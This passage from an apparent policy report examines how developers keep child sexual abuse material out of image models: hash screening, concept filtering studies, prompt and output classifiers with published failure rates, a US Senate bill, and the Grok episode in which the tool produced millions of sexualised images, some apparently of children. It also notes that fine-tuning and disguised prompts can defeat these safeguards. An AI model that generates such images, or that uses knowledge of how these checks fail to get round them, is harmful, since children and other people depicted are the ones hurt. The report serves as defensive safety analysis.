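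Runway, which once distributed Stable Diffusion 1.5, now describes a similar approach in *Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026). The company says it uses hash matching, child-safety classifiers and language models to keep sexual content involving minors or adults out of its training data. It says it sent 516 reports to NCMEC in 2025, but not whether any of them involved material from its training data.

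OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says that the company detects and removes CSAM from its training data and reports confirmed material. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) makes a weaker claim, that classifiers "help prevent or reduce" the use of harmful content, including sexual content involving minors. The weaker claim is more realistic, since no filter catches everything. The system card gives detailed results for the filters on prompts and outputs but none for the filtering of the training data.

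European law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and the authorities have been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. The official form has a section on illegal content, but developers need only give a general description of what they did about it. The form describes measures to remove such content as "advisable" if the data is likely to contain any, and names CSAM as an example. Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), its summary for FLUX 3, fills this section with one sentence about following the law and best practices and a link to a company policy, which is less than the company had volunteered six months earlier.

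Many developers have published even less. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a review by researchers at Trinity College Dublin, found 80 summaries but could not find one for 46 other models that seemed to need one, including OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Imagen 4 Fast. The review gave Midjourney's summary a D for transparency. The grades cover the summaries as a whole, so a poor grade does not mean that a company screens badly for CSAM, only that outsiders have little information with which to judge.

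A more useful disclosure would state what share of the data the company compared with hash lists, whose lists it used, how many matches people confirmed, and what data its reused components were trained on. None of this would reveal where the images were. The number of confirmed matches matters because flagged images can be harmless, as almost all of the million that Amazon flagged in 2025 turned out to be.

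### The PROACTIV AI Data Act

A bill before the US Senate would encourage screening without requiring it. John Cornyn, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced it on 22 July 2025. The *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards for the federal government, one year from the bill's enactment to publish a voluntary framework for finding, removing and reporting CSAM in training data. The National Science Foundation would support research into better methods.

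The framework would apply to developers and to people who specialise in collecting training data, so it would probably cover an organisation like LAION. It would not apply to companies that only build other people's models into their products. It would cover only datasets built with automated crawlers or scraping tools. These are the main source of the problem, but the restriction could leave out collections assembled by hand.

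In return, the bill would protect developers and data collectors from lawsuits for finding, removing or reporting CSAM in a scraped dataset, provided they had followed the framework. The protection would not cover intentional misconduct, malice, recklessness or gross negligence, or anyone who had sexually exploited a child to produce images. Existing duties to report CSAM would stay the same.

This could help developers who avoid searching their data because they fear the legal consequences of finding abuse images. But the protection appears to cover only the screening. A survivor could probably still sue a company for training a model on images of her abuse, as the plaintiff in the case against xAI has done. That limit seems sensible, because a company that screens carelessly and then trains on images it missed should still be held responsible.

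According to *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), from Senator Cornyn's office, the bill would help stop image generators from creating child pornography. Screening for known CSAM would keep victims' images out of new models, which is a good enough reason to do it, but it would leave in place most of the material that a model can combine to generate abusive images.

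The bill was still with the Senate Commerce Committee in July 2026, a year after its introduction, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*. If both houses don't pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

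## Does removing all images of children, or all sexual images, prevent the combination?

With the software available today, removing either kind of image probably doesn't prevent the combination. Creţu and colleagues removed most of the images of children from two datasets and trained new models on what was left. Those models still needed at most 12 attempts for a 95% chance of drawing a child wearing glasses, which the study used as a harmless proxy for abuse images. Stability AI removed adult content from the training data of Stable Diffusion 2, but researchers could still get sexually explicit pictures from it.

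OpenAI went further in 2021 and trained a small model without pictures of people. Its testers could not get the model to produce a recognisable person. This is the best result for any filtered image model, but few developers would accept a model that can't draw people.

### Choosing what to remove

A model may be able to combine children and sexual content even if it has only seen them separately. Concept filtering therefore removes one of the two from the training data, or a broader concept that includes it, such as people.

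In symbols, let D be the dataset and let L(x) be true when image x shows the chosen concept. The developer wants to train on

$$D' = \{x \in D : L(x) = \text{false}\}$$

but nobody can look at billions of images to find out L(x) for each. The developer has to use a detector, which misses some images that show the concept and wrongly removes others that don't.

The choice of concept determines what the model loses and whom the filter protects.

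| Concept removed | What complete removal should prevent | What legitimate users lose |
|---|---|---|
| People | Sexual images of anyone | Every picture with a person in it |
| Children | Any picture of a child | Picture books, family scenes, school materials |
| Sexual content | Sexual images of anyone | Adult content, and probably some art and medical images |

Removing sexual content also makes non-consensual intimate imagery of adults harder to produce, which removing images of children does not. Discussions of CSAM tend to overlook this advantage. Most companies also have less use for sexual images than for pictures of children.

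Creţu and colleagues nevertheless chose to remove children, because "person under 18" is a narrower and clearer concept than "sexually explicit conduct". Their definition covers drawings, sculptures and partial images of a child's body, since a model could learn a child's shape from any of these. The clearer concept can still be harder to detect. The software at Metaphysic, the visual effects company, was better at recognising sexual content than at estimating ages. Kale and colleagues add that some images, such as medical pictures of children, are hard to assign to either category.

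### Two early filtered models

OpenAI's model without people was a small version of the image generator GLIDE. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) explains that releasing the full model would have made convincing fakes much easier to produce. The researchers collected several hundred million images from the internet, removed those that contained people along with some violent images and hate symbols, and trained the small model on the rest. They then tried to make it produce images it shouldn't, and found no case in which it drew a recognisable human. They took this as a sign that their filter had missed few enough pictures of people to prevent the model from drawing them.

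The result is encouraging, but the model was also much worse at unusual combinations, such as a hedgehog using a calculator, than a model of the same size trained on OpenAI's full dataset. Some of its failure to draw people could reflect this general lack of skill. The filter's protection was also incomplete. The model could still edit existing pictures, and when Nichol and colleagues paired it with a separate model trained on unfiltered images, the pair produced some recognisable facial expressions. A developer who filters the data for one component but reuses another trained on unfiltered data can bring back part of what the filter removed.

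Stability AI took a different approach in November 2022, training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on a selection of images from LAION-5B after using LAION's own detector to remove adult content, according to the company's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, said the purpose was to protect children. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes him as telling users, "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model" (NSFW, "not safe for work", is the industry's usual label for sexual images). He said one of the two had to be removed, and he chose to keep the images of children.

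Some users called this censorship. They also complained that the model no longer imitated celebrities or particular artists. Fortune (2022) reported that those losses came from a change in how the model processed text, and that only the loss of sexual content came from cleaning the data.

The filter was incomplete. According to Microsoft's published description of version 2.1, it only partially mitigates the problem, and Creţu and colleagues cite two later studies in which the Stable Diffusion 2 models still generated sexually explicit content. Mostaque also reassured his critics that they could add sexual content back through fine-tuning. This undermines his own argument, because an open model that can draw children is then safe only with users who don't add that content back.

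### Finding the children

Nobody tested the option Mostaque rejected, removing images of children, until Creţu and colleagues published their experiments in December 2025. They first checked whether software could find all the children in a dataset, using more than 20 methods. Some estimated the age of each face, some asked an AI model whether a picture showed a child, and some searched the captions for words like "toddler". They scored the methods on pictures that people had already labelled by hand, about 10,000 pictures of people from the CC3M dataset and 2,000 from LAION-Face, a collection of images with human faces.

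No method found every image of a child. The best method on CC3M, which used both the picture and its caption, found 93.9% of the images of children but also flagged 35.0% of the other images. The best method on LAION-Face found 92.4% and wrongly flagged 13.3% of the others. That method would have taken about 33 years to run on all of LAION-Face, so Creţu and colleagues used the CC3M method on both datasets.

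| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Images before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Share of images of children that the method found | 93.9% | 87.3% |
| Share of the whole dataset removed | 27.2% | 26.7% |
| Images of children left (estimate) | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Images of children as a share of what was left | 0.6% | 2.1% |

The last row follows from the others. Before filtering, about 7% of the images in CC3M and 12% of those in LAION-Face showed children, so the filter made them much rarer in both. But most of the images it removed did not show a child. By the same estimates, only about a quarter of those removed from CC3M and two fifths of those removed from LAION-Face did.

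Both problems are worse with a web-scale dataset. If 7% of the 2.3 billion images in the English part of LAION-5B show children and the software misses 6% of those, about 10 million images of children will remain. Checking the images one after another would take more than ten years, although a large company could split the work among many machines.

The missed images may not all matter equally, since a model probably learns less from a tiny figure at the back of a crowd than from a portrait. Creţu and colleagues suggest studying which pictures of children contribute to a model's ability to generate abusive images. If clear pictures contribute most, a detector could target those and remove less harmless data.

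### How many attempts does it take?

No test can show that a model will never produce a certain picture, because nobody can try every possible prompt. Creţu and colleagues therefore measure how many attempts someone would need for a good chance of success. Let r be the probability that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − r)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. The difficulty is the smallest n for which

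$$1 - (1 - r)^n \ge \alpha$$

where α is the chosen probability, 95% in their experiments.

Suppose an unfiltered model succeeds half the time. Four attempts give a 93.8% chance of at least one success and five give 96.9%, so the difficulty is 5. If filtering cuts the success rate to 1%, the difficulty rises to 299.

That apparently large improvement amounts to little if attempts are quick. At ten seconds per picture, the filter adds about 49 minutes of waiting. Creţu and colleagues suggest that a developer could instead set a minimum time, such as 20 years. At the same speed, 20 years allows about 63 million attempts, so the success rate would have to be below about one in 21 million.

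The formula also treats each attempt as an independent random draw from the same set of prompts. Users learn from their failures, so they may need fewer attempts than it predicts.

### What the filter achieved

Creţu and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on each dataset, using the same design as the first versions of Stable Diffusion. They then asked people recruited online how confident they were that each picture showed a child wearing glasses. A picture counted as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident.

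Filtering clearly had an effect, and raters were much less confident about the filtered models' pictures. But the difficulty was only 12 for the model trained on CC3M and 9 for the one trained on LAION-Face, meaning roughly 23% and 30% of attempts succeeded. When the researchers tried harder to get the picture they wanted, the difficulty fell to 9 and 7. Koltermann (2026), in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, a summary from Creţu's research institute, estimates that the filter adds no more than about ten attempts for a determined user.

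The filter had a larger effect on how old the children looked. Raters put their average age at between seven and eight in the unfiltered models' pictures, and at about 15 in the filtered models'. After adjusting for style and quality, the gap was more than seven years, and it was still more than six when the researchers tried harder.

This makes the low numbers of attempts harder to interpret. An invented person has no real age, and a figure who looks 15 to one rater may look 19 to another, so some of the images counted as successes may show young adults. If success had required a picture of a child under ten, the filtered models would probably have needed many more attempts, so the filter may have been more effective than a difficulty of 12 suggests. But a picture of a 15-year-old being abused is still CSAM, because the law protects everyone under 18.

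Fine-tuning undid nearly all of this protection. In a separate test, it taught a model a harmless concept that was missing from its training data. Even perfect filtering would therefore not secure a model with open weights.

### Damage to harmless pictures

Removing pictures of children also removes the other things in those pictures. Creţu and colleagues asked each model for 50 pictures each of a playground, a woman and a mother. The filtered LAION-Face model had more trouble drawing playgrounds. The CC3M model did not, probably because more than half of the pictures in CC3M contain no people, which left plenty of empty playgrounds to learn from. Every picture in LAION-Face contains a face, and the faces in playground pictures are mostly children's.

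After filtering, mothers became easier for the models to draw but looked older. Koltermann notes that the unfiltered models often showed a mother with a baby, and that the babies disappeared after filtering. The filtered LAION-Face model was also more likely to produce a painting than a photograph when asked for a woman or a mother. The researchers also thought they saw more mothers with head coverings, though they didn't test this formally.

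Creţu and colleagues tried a filter that wrongly removed fewer pictures, to see whether false alarms were to blame. The mothers generated by the LAION-Face model no longer looked significantly older, and the women it generated were no longer more often painted, but the CC3M model now had trouble generating playgrounds. The researchers expect larger datasets to make such subjects easy to generate again, because more examples would survive the filter. They don't expect this to fix changes in how people look, because the filter would still remove pictures of some kinds of mother more often than others.

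A standard score of overall picture quality barely registered any of this. Developers who rely on such scores could conclude that filtering costs nothing.

The bigger drawback of removing images of children is the intended effect, that the model depicts children less reliably. Someone illustrating a school leaflet wants a picture of a seven-year-old within one or two attempts and will probably switch to another model if most of the pictures show teenagers. A person who wants abusive images has more reason to keep trying. A filter that only lowers the success rate is therefore likely to put off legitimate users before the people it was meant to stop.

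### Removing unsafe images instead

No published study appears to have repeated this experiment with sexual images as the concept removed. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) came closest in *No Safe Dose*. They trained models on up to about eight million images and varied the share that a classifier had labelled unsafe. The label covered nine categories, including nudity, sexual content, violence and weapons. They then gave each model 10,000 prompts, nine tenths of them written to provoke unsafe images, and counted how often it produced one.

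| Training data | Unsafe pictures produced |
|---|---|
| 9.6% unsafe images | 26.4% |
| 1.2% unsafe images (the original mix) | 20.6% |
| None that the main classifier called unsafe | 16.6% |
| None that any of four classifiers called unsafe | 13.6% |

Cleaner data made the models safer, but the rate of unsafe outputs stayed well above zero. The filter can't have missed enough unsafe training images to explain this, because the other classifiers also rated most of the remaining images safe. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the models were probably composing unsafe pictures from safe parts. A model trained on filtered web photographs, rather than the AI-generated images used for the others, had an even higher rate, 23.1%.

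However, the overall rate is a poor guide to sexual content. A model can draw a humiliating scene without unsafe examples, because the humiliation depends on context, but it has to learn somewhere what a naked body looks like. The results fit this explanation, since nudity and sexual content followed the training data most closely, while hate and self-harm hardly followed it. In the original mix, nudity made up 28% of the unsafe images but accounted for 1.8 of the 4.1 percentage points that those images added to the rate.

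This is fairly good evidence that removing sexual images works better than the headline figures suggest. Friedrich and colleagues also found no loss of quality, but they used the kind of overall scores that did not reflect the changes to playgrounds and mothers. They did not train on illegal images or test for them, and they warn against reading their results as evidence about CSAM.

### Do the results apply to commercial models?

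Creţu and colleagues trained their models on far fewer images than commercial models learn from. They expect filtering to work even less well at a larger scale, because a detector that misses 6% of children leaves more of them in a bigger dataset, and because bigger models combine concepts better. They point out that the model trained on the larger dataset needed fewer attempts, 9 rather than 12. But the filter also worked less well on that dataset, and children made up more than three times as large a share of the remaining images. The comparison therefore can't show whether the number of remaining images of children or their share made the difference.

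Friedrich and colleagues did separate the number of unsafe images from their share of the dataset, and found that the share mattered. Removing the same fraction of unsafe images worked about equally well with one million images as with eight million. When the same 96,000 unsafe images made up a larger share of a smaller dataset, the model produced more unsafe pictures. Tripling the size of the model made almost no difference. If this also holds for images of children, a detector that finds 94% of them would protect a large model about as well as a small one. That would still be poor protection, and a result from eight million images may not hold for two billion.

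Using glasses as a proxy for sexual content is a more serious limitation. The experiments on combining concepts suggest that glasses are easier to add to a child than sexual content. If so, abusive images might take more than 12 attempts, and the people in them might look even older.

Creţu and colleagues also removed only one of the two concepts, leaving in pictures of glasses. A developer could remove both children and sexual content, leaving the model few examples of either. This might make the combination much harder to generate, since it requires both, but nobody seems to have measured the effect. Legitimate users would also face the drawbacks of both removals.

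If a company has to choose one, removing sexual content looks like the better option. It also protects adults and takes less away from legitimate users, and Friedrich and colleagues found that nudity is among the things filtering reduces most. The evidence is indirect, though, because the only direct test with a stand-in for CSAM removed images of children instead.

### Why filtering lasted longer in language models

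Filtering has worked better in language models. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed biology documents that could help someone build a weapon, and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. The filtered models knew much less about the subject than models trained on unfiltered data, and were just as good at everything else the researchers tested. They also resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training.

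In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found something similar using medicine as a harmless proxy. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering became more effective as the models grew, whereas Creţu and colleagues expect the opposite for images.

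O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned extensively, so too little fine-tuning doesn't explain the difference. Examples that filtering missed don't fully explain it either, because fine-tuning also worked on the image model trained without any examples of the concept.

O'Brien and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents, and fails for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Drawing a child is probably closer to the second group, though it doesn't fit neatly into either. A model trained on millions of images of adults can already draw faces, hands, clothes and skin, so it has comparatively little left to learn. A language model trained on ordinary biology has much less of a head start, because that material doesn't include which mutation made a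 particular virus spread.

The material needed to restore the ability also differs. O'Brien and colleagues expect the main obstacle to restoring dangerous knowledge to be getting good text. The collection they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make, whereas pictures of everyday subjects are plentiful.

Some of the contrast comes from how the researchers define success. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models partly with four-option multiple-choice questions, where a score of about 25% means the knowledge is gone, because guessing would do as well. The filtered CC3M model drew a child wearing glasses in about 23% of attempts, so a user can get the picture within minutes. A language model also has to get many separate facts right to be dangerous, but a single picture can do harm.

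Even unrelated fine-tuning affected the two kinds of model differently. Training the filtered language models further on encyclopedia articles did not bring back their dangerous knowledge. But when Friedrich and colleagues trained their cleanest image model further on attractive, entirely safe pictures, the share of its pictures that were unsafe rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. They think the model may simply have become better at drawing, which made its unsafe pictures more recognisable.

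The language models could still use dangerous information if someone included it in the prompt, much as the filtered version of GLIDE could still edit a picture that someone gave it.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a language model on filtered text while repeatedly pushing it away from the unwanted subject, again medicine. Restoring the knowledge then took more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as it did after filtering alone. Nobody appears to have tried this on an image generator. Using it against CSAM directly would mean training on images that developers are not allowed to possess. They would have to suppress all images of children or all sexual content instead, and legitimate users would lose the same things as they do with filtering.

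## How does filtering prompts and outputs compare with curating the data?

If a company keeps its model on its own servers, filtering prompts, uploaded images and generated images probably prevents more abusive images than curating the training data does. Filters work no matter how the model learned to make such images, and the company can improve them at any time. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.5 with prompts written to produce forbidden sexual images, about one in 190 got such an image past the filters.

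Prompt and output filters do not protect people if the company leaves them off or sets them too loosely. According to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), xAI's Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Output filtering also does not help victims whose abuse images are already in the training data.

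### What a closed service can check

The provider can stop a request at several points. In ChatGPT Images 2.5, a language model first checks the prompt and refuses it if it breaks OpenAI's rules. Refusing at this stage saves the computation needed to generate an image. The check catches people who ask openly but is weaker against people who disguise what they want, and Kale and colleagues describe text-to-image models as particularly vulnerable to disguised requests.

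If the user uploads a picture, the provider can compare its hash with the hashes of known CSAM. NCMEC also offers a list for AI-generated CSAM, according to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, so a provider can recognise synthetic images that analysts have already seen. Detecting images that are not on any list requires a classifier. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counted fewer than five such classifiers on the market in April 2026, and most platforms that disclose which one they use name Thorn's or Google's.

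Checks on uploads also stop some abuse that doesn't involve generating images. For example, OpenAI has caught users uploading CSAM and asking ChatGPT to describe it in detail. But neither hash matching nor a CSAM classifier should flag an ordinary photograph of a child, which may be all someone needs to make an abusive image.

Refusal training teaches the model itself to turn down abusive requests, usually by training it further on examples of them. This changes the model's weights, so the refusals remain when the developer releases the model, but Kale and colleagues note that users can easily reverse them by fine-tuning. Refusal training also tends to work best on requests like those in the examples, and people who want abusive images keep changing how they ask.

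After the model generates an image, another model can inspect it before the user sees it. This catches disguised requests that got through the earlier checks, and sexual images that nobody asked for. Hash matching is little help here because most generated images are new. The inspecting model has to estimate age from appearance, so it will probably make most of its mistakes with people who look close to 18.

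Finally, the provider can act against the user. OpenAI said in 2025 that it bans anyone who tries to upload or generate CSAM and reports them to NCMEC. Some return with new accounts, and OpenAI has investigators who look for them. If the person is using another company's app built on OpenAI's models, the ban depends on that company. OpenAI tells the company about the user and says it cuts off developers who persistently fail to act.

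In November 2026 OpenAI added warnings to ChatGPT that interrupt attempts to find abusive material and direct people to specialist help. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI also deletes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to account closure or a report to the authorities.

### Published error rates

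OpenAI is unusual in publishing how often its checks fail. It wrote prompts intended to produce forbidden images, ran them through the whole system, and had software label the outputs. These are the results for sexual content.

| Model | Harmless picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 (Flare) | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |
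| ChatGPT Images 2.5 (Sunburst) | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |

The percentages are consistent with four, two and one of 193 prompts getting through. With so few failures, chance could explain the whole improvement, and OpenAI found none of the differences in the last column statistically significant. One failure in 193 is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 3%.

Taken at face value, a rate of 0.52% means someone would need 577 attempts for a 95% chance of success. One of Creţu and colleagues' filtered models took only 12 attempts to produce an image of a child wearing glasses. The tests are too different for a direct comparison, but a gap this large suggests good output filters make a bigger difference than concept filtering.

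OpenAI's figures cover sexual images in general, not CSAM, which it can't legally use in tests. Its checks might work better or worse on CSAM, because OpenAI runs extra evaluations for high-risk categories involving minors, but identifying CSAM also requires judging age.

Bans make repeated attempts much less useful. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s and gets the user banned for good with probability b. The chance that the user ever succeeds is

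$$\frac{s}{s+b}$$

If s is 0.52% and one attempt in ten leads to a ban, the user has about a 5% chance of ever succeeding. Without bans, a user who kept trying would almost certainly succeed. A banned user who opens a new account gets another 5% chance, so this protection depends heavily on how hard it is to open one.

Small error rates still matter in a service this large. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), which announced the next version, reports usage of 4 billion images a week. Suppose that one request in a million sought a forbidden sexual image and that the checks wrongly blocked one harmless request in 10,000. Both shares are invented for illustration. If 0.52% of the forbidden requests succeeded, about 20 would get through each week, while the checks would block about 400,000 harmless requests. OpenAI's report on Images 2.5 doesn't say how many harmless requests the checks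 refuse, so outsiders can't tell how often the system blocks ordinary users to keep its failure rate low.

OpenAI has also published results for a separate CSAM classifier, trained with NCMEC's help and released in November 2026. OpenAI estimated that on users' uploads it would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Each flag would therefore be about 1.9 times as likely to be right (1/0.52), and reviewers would save time and have fewer images to look at.

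Companies that tried the classifier early reported different kinds of results. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image models, confirmed that 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags were previously unknown CSAM. At the video company invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. Both figures concern how often flags were justified, so they don't show how much abuse the classifier missed. SafetyKit, which makes moderation software, measured this for drawings and animations that sexualise children and found that the classifier detected 90% of them.

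The classifier works much less well for Black children. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that its main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It missed images of Black children two and a half to four times as often. They praise OpenAI for publishing the gap and expect other classifiers to have similar ones, but nobody can check because the other developers don't publish such results.

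### Why the source of the ability doesn't matter

An output filter checks the finished image, so it works the same way whether the model learned from abuse images, combined harmless concepts, or gained the ability through fine-tuning on the provider's own service. Data curation has to address the first two separately and can't address the third.

Let r be the chance that the model would draw an abusive image if nothing stopped it. Let m₁ be the share of such requests that the prompt check misses, and m₂ the share of the resulting pictures that the output check misses. The chance that the user receives an abusive image is

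$$P = r \times m_1 \times m_2$$

If the prompt check misses 10% and the output check misses 5%, even a model that always produced what the user wanted (r = 1) would deliver an abusive image only once in 200 attempts. In practice, the output check may do worse than when tested separately, because requests that get past the prompt check are likely to be harder to catch.

Filters on prompts and outputs protect only as long as the provider maintains them. A provider may loosen them because customers complain about refusals or because sexual content attracts subscribers. With open weights, the person running the model decides whether to use any filters, and Kale and colleagues conclude that content moderation is not feasible for such models.

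### Editing a photograph of a real person

Many image services now let users upload a picture and describe how to change it. OpenAI (2025) listed this kind of editing among the new risks when it built image generation into GPT-4o. Such a model can take a child's likeness from a single upload instead of from its training images, so removing every abuse image from the training data would not prevent this harm.

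Offenders use edited pictures for blackmail, among other things. Kale and colleagues cite a survey in which 13% of American victims of sexual extortion said the offender had used AI to make the material. In another survey, one in 17 Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had been victims of deepfake nudes.

Removing all sexual images from the training data would help more, because the model would learn less about what to add. But the model could still put someone in a bikini, which it can learn about from holiday photographs and clothing catalogues. Most people would not want a stranger to do this to a picture of them, and especially not to a picture of their child.

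Editing is also harder to check than generation from text alone, because a harmless family photograph and a harmless instruction to change someone's outfit may be harmful together. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, the safety report for the model it released in April 2026, describes checks on the prompt, the upload and the finished picture. For Images 2.5, five months later, OpenAI added a check on the upload and prompt together to spot malicious edits. Even this check can't establish whether the person in the photograph agreed to the change, so a cautious provider has to refuse some edits that the person wanted.

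### Grok

In late December 2025, Elon Musk announced that users of X, his social network, could with one click have Grok edit any image posted there. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies harmful content online, later estimated how many sexualised images Grok had made and posted to X from 29 December, when use of the feature took off, to the end of 8 January.

Its researchers took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made in that period. An AI tool classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as photorealistic sexualised images of people. To find those of children, the researchers used AI to help pick out candidates and then checked by hand that the person was clearly under 18, which left 101 images. They scaled this number up to the whole period:

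$$\frac{101}{20{,}000} \times 4.6 \text{ million} \approx 23{,}000$$

Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. For the total of three million, the AI tool's mistakes matter more. The Center reports that the tool has an F1 score of 95%, which combines the share of its flags that are right with the share of sexualised images it finds. If the tool did equally well on this sample, the true total could be from about 2.7 million to 3.3 million.

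The definition of "sexualised" matters more than either error. It includes anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, so the 23,000 images are not a count of CSAM, and many may have been legal. But the figure probably leaves out some older teenagers, because it includes only people who were clearly under 18. The researchers didn't look at the prompts or the original photographs, so they can't say how many images Grok made without the consent of the people in them, or how many of the originals were already sexualised.

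Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. That is compatible with the estimate, because a picture can meet the Center's definition without showing a naked child. His statement also doesn't address the concern about images of children in underwear or sexual poses.

X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January, which reduced the number of people who could misuse it but didn't make misuse impossible. On 14 January it added technical restrictions on undressing people, which addressed the harm itself. Both changes came within about two weeks of the surge. Training a new model on cleaner data would almost certainly have taken longer, and the new model could still have put people in bikinis.

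On 23 November 2026, the attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia filed separate lawsuits against Musk's companies. They argue that the companies harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards when they designed and launched the chatbot Grok, as Rankin (2026) reports in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. According to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026), the companies promoted X and Grok as safe while failing to stop Grok from generating CSAM and sexualised images of people without their consent. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, says the companies treated the lack of safety measures as a selling point and advertised it as "spicy mode".

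Nanguneri (2026) reports in *Oregon sues Musk company over tool on X* that Oregon wants the company to give up any profits from the tool. Blair and Lewis (2026) report in *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* that Virginia is suing under its consumer protection law and seeks up to $2,500 per violation. The states still have to prove their allegations. Unlike the survivor who accuses xAI of training Grok on abuse images, they can make their central argument without knowing what was in the training data.

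xAI has blamed at least one user. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man whom it accuses of using Grok to generate CSAM, which Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes as apparently the first case of its kind. xAI says he designed his prompts to defeat Grok's safeguards. That may be true of him, but it doesn't explain the millions of images from December and January. So many people could hardly have found ways around strong safeguards in 11 days.

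### Costs and benefits

Data curation covers two quite different measures, removing known abuse images and filtering out whole concepts, so the table treats them separately.

| | Removing known abuse images | Concept filtering | Output filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Before training | Before training | At every request |
| Main cost | Scanning the dataset and reviewing matches | Scanning the dataset and losing many harmless images | Computing and staff for as long as the service runs |
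| Effect on harmless uses | Almost none | Poorer pictures of children, or no sexual content for adults | Some wrongly refused requests |
| Updates | Only by training again | Only by training again | At any time |
| After release of the weights | Remains, but users can fine-tune on abuse images | Remains, but fine-tuning can undo most of it | Users can switch it off |
| Victims in the training data | Keeps their known images out of training | Removes the images it detects | Leaves their images in training, but may block pictures of them |

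The running costs of output filtering include paying human reviewers. OpenAI gives its new classifier free to organisations it approves, but ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that these organisations must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST, a non-profit, offers free software for reviewing and reporting, but a small company still has to find people who can do this distressing work.

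The best argument for combining the approaches is that each covers some of the other's failures. In the formula above, curation lowers r and output filtering lowers m₁ and m₂, so their effects multiply. If curation halves r and the checks stop 99% of what remains, one abusive image gets through for every 200 that an uncurated, unchecked model would have produced. Curation also leaves some protection in place if the checks break, someone steals the weights, or a new owner loosens the rules.

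The benefit may be smaller than the multiplication suggests. Creţu and colleagues' filtered models generated older-looking children, and an output check would probably be worse at distinguishing them from young adults. Filtering children out of the training data could therefore lower r but raise m₂.

Every developer should start by removing known abuse images from the training data. This costs little compared with training a model, and it is the only one of the three measures that aims directly to protect the victims shown in those images.

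After that, a closed service should usually put any further money into output filtering. Halving the share of abusive pictures that the checks miss lowers the risk as much as halving r, without retraining the model or making its legitimate pictures of children worse. Better checks can also stop harmful edits of real photographs, which curation mostly can't. A company that builds its product on someone else's model has little choice but to rely on filtering, because it doesn't control the training data.

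The main objection to relying on filters is that it means trusting companies to keep them on, and the Grok episode gives regulators good reason not to. A company can loosen a filter overnight, whereas adding back data removed by curation requires more training. Regulators could require curation, or they could require effective output checks and penalise companies that drop them. For closed services, the second option seems better, because curation alone would not have prevented most of what Grok produced.

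The priorities change for a developer who plans to release the model's weights, because users can then choose not to run the output filters. Data curation deserves more of the money in that case, even though fine-tuning can undo much of its effect.

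## What can be done about open models already trained on tainted data?

Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. The remaining options are to make the model harder to find, to act against the people who adapt it for abuse, and to offer a better replacement. Removing it from the main hosting sites is the most useful immediate step. This takes little effort and deters casual users, but it does not stop offenders who already have copies. Developers can also remove a concept from a model's weights or train a model to resist harmful fine-tuning, but these methods protect only new releases.

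The main example is Stable Diffusion 1.5. The company that published it removed it from the largest hosting site in August 2024, nearly two years after its release. By then, people had built thousands of other models from it.

### How Stable Diffusion 1.5 spread

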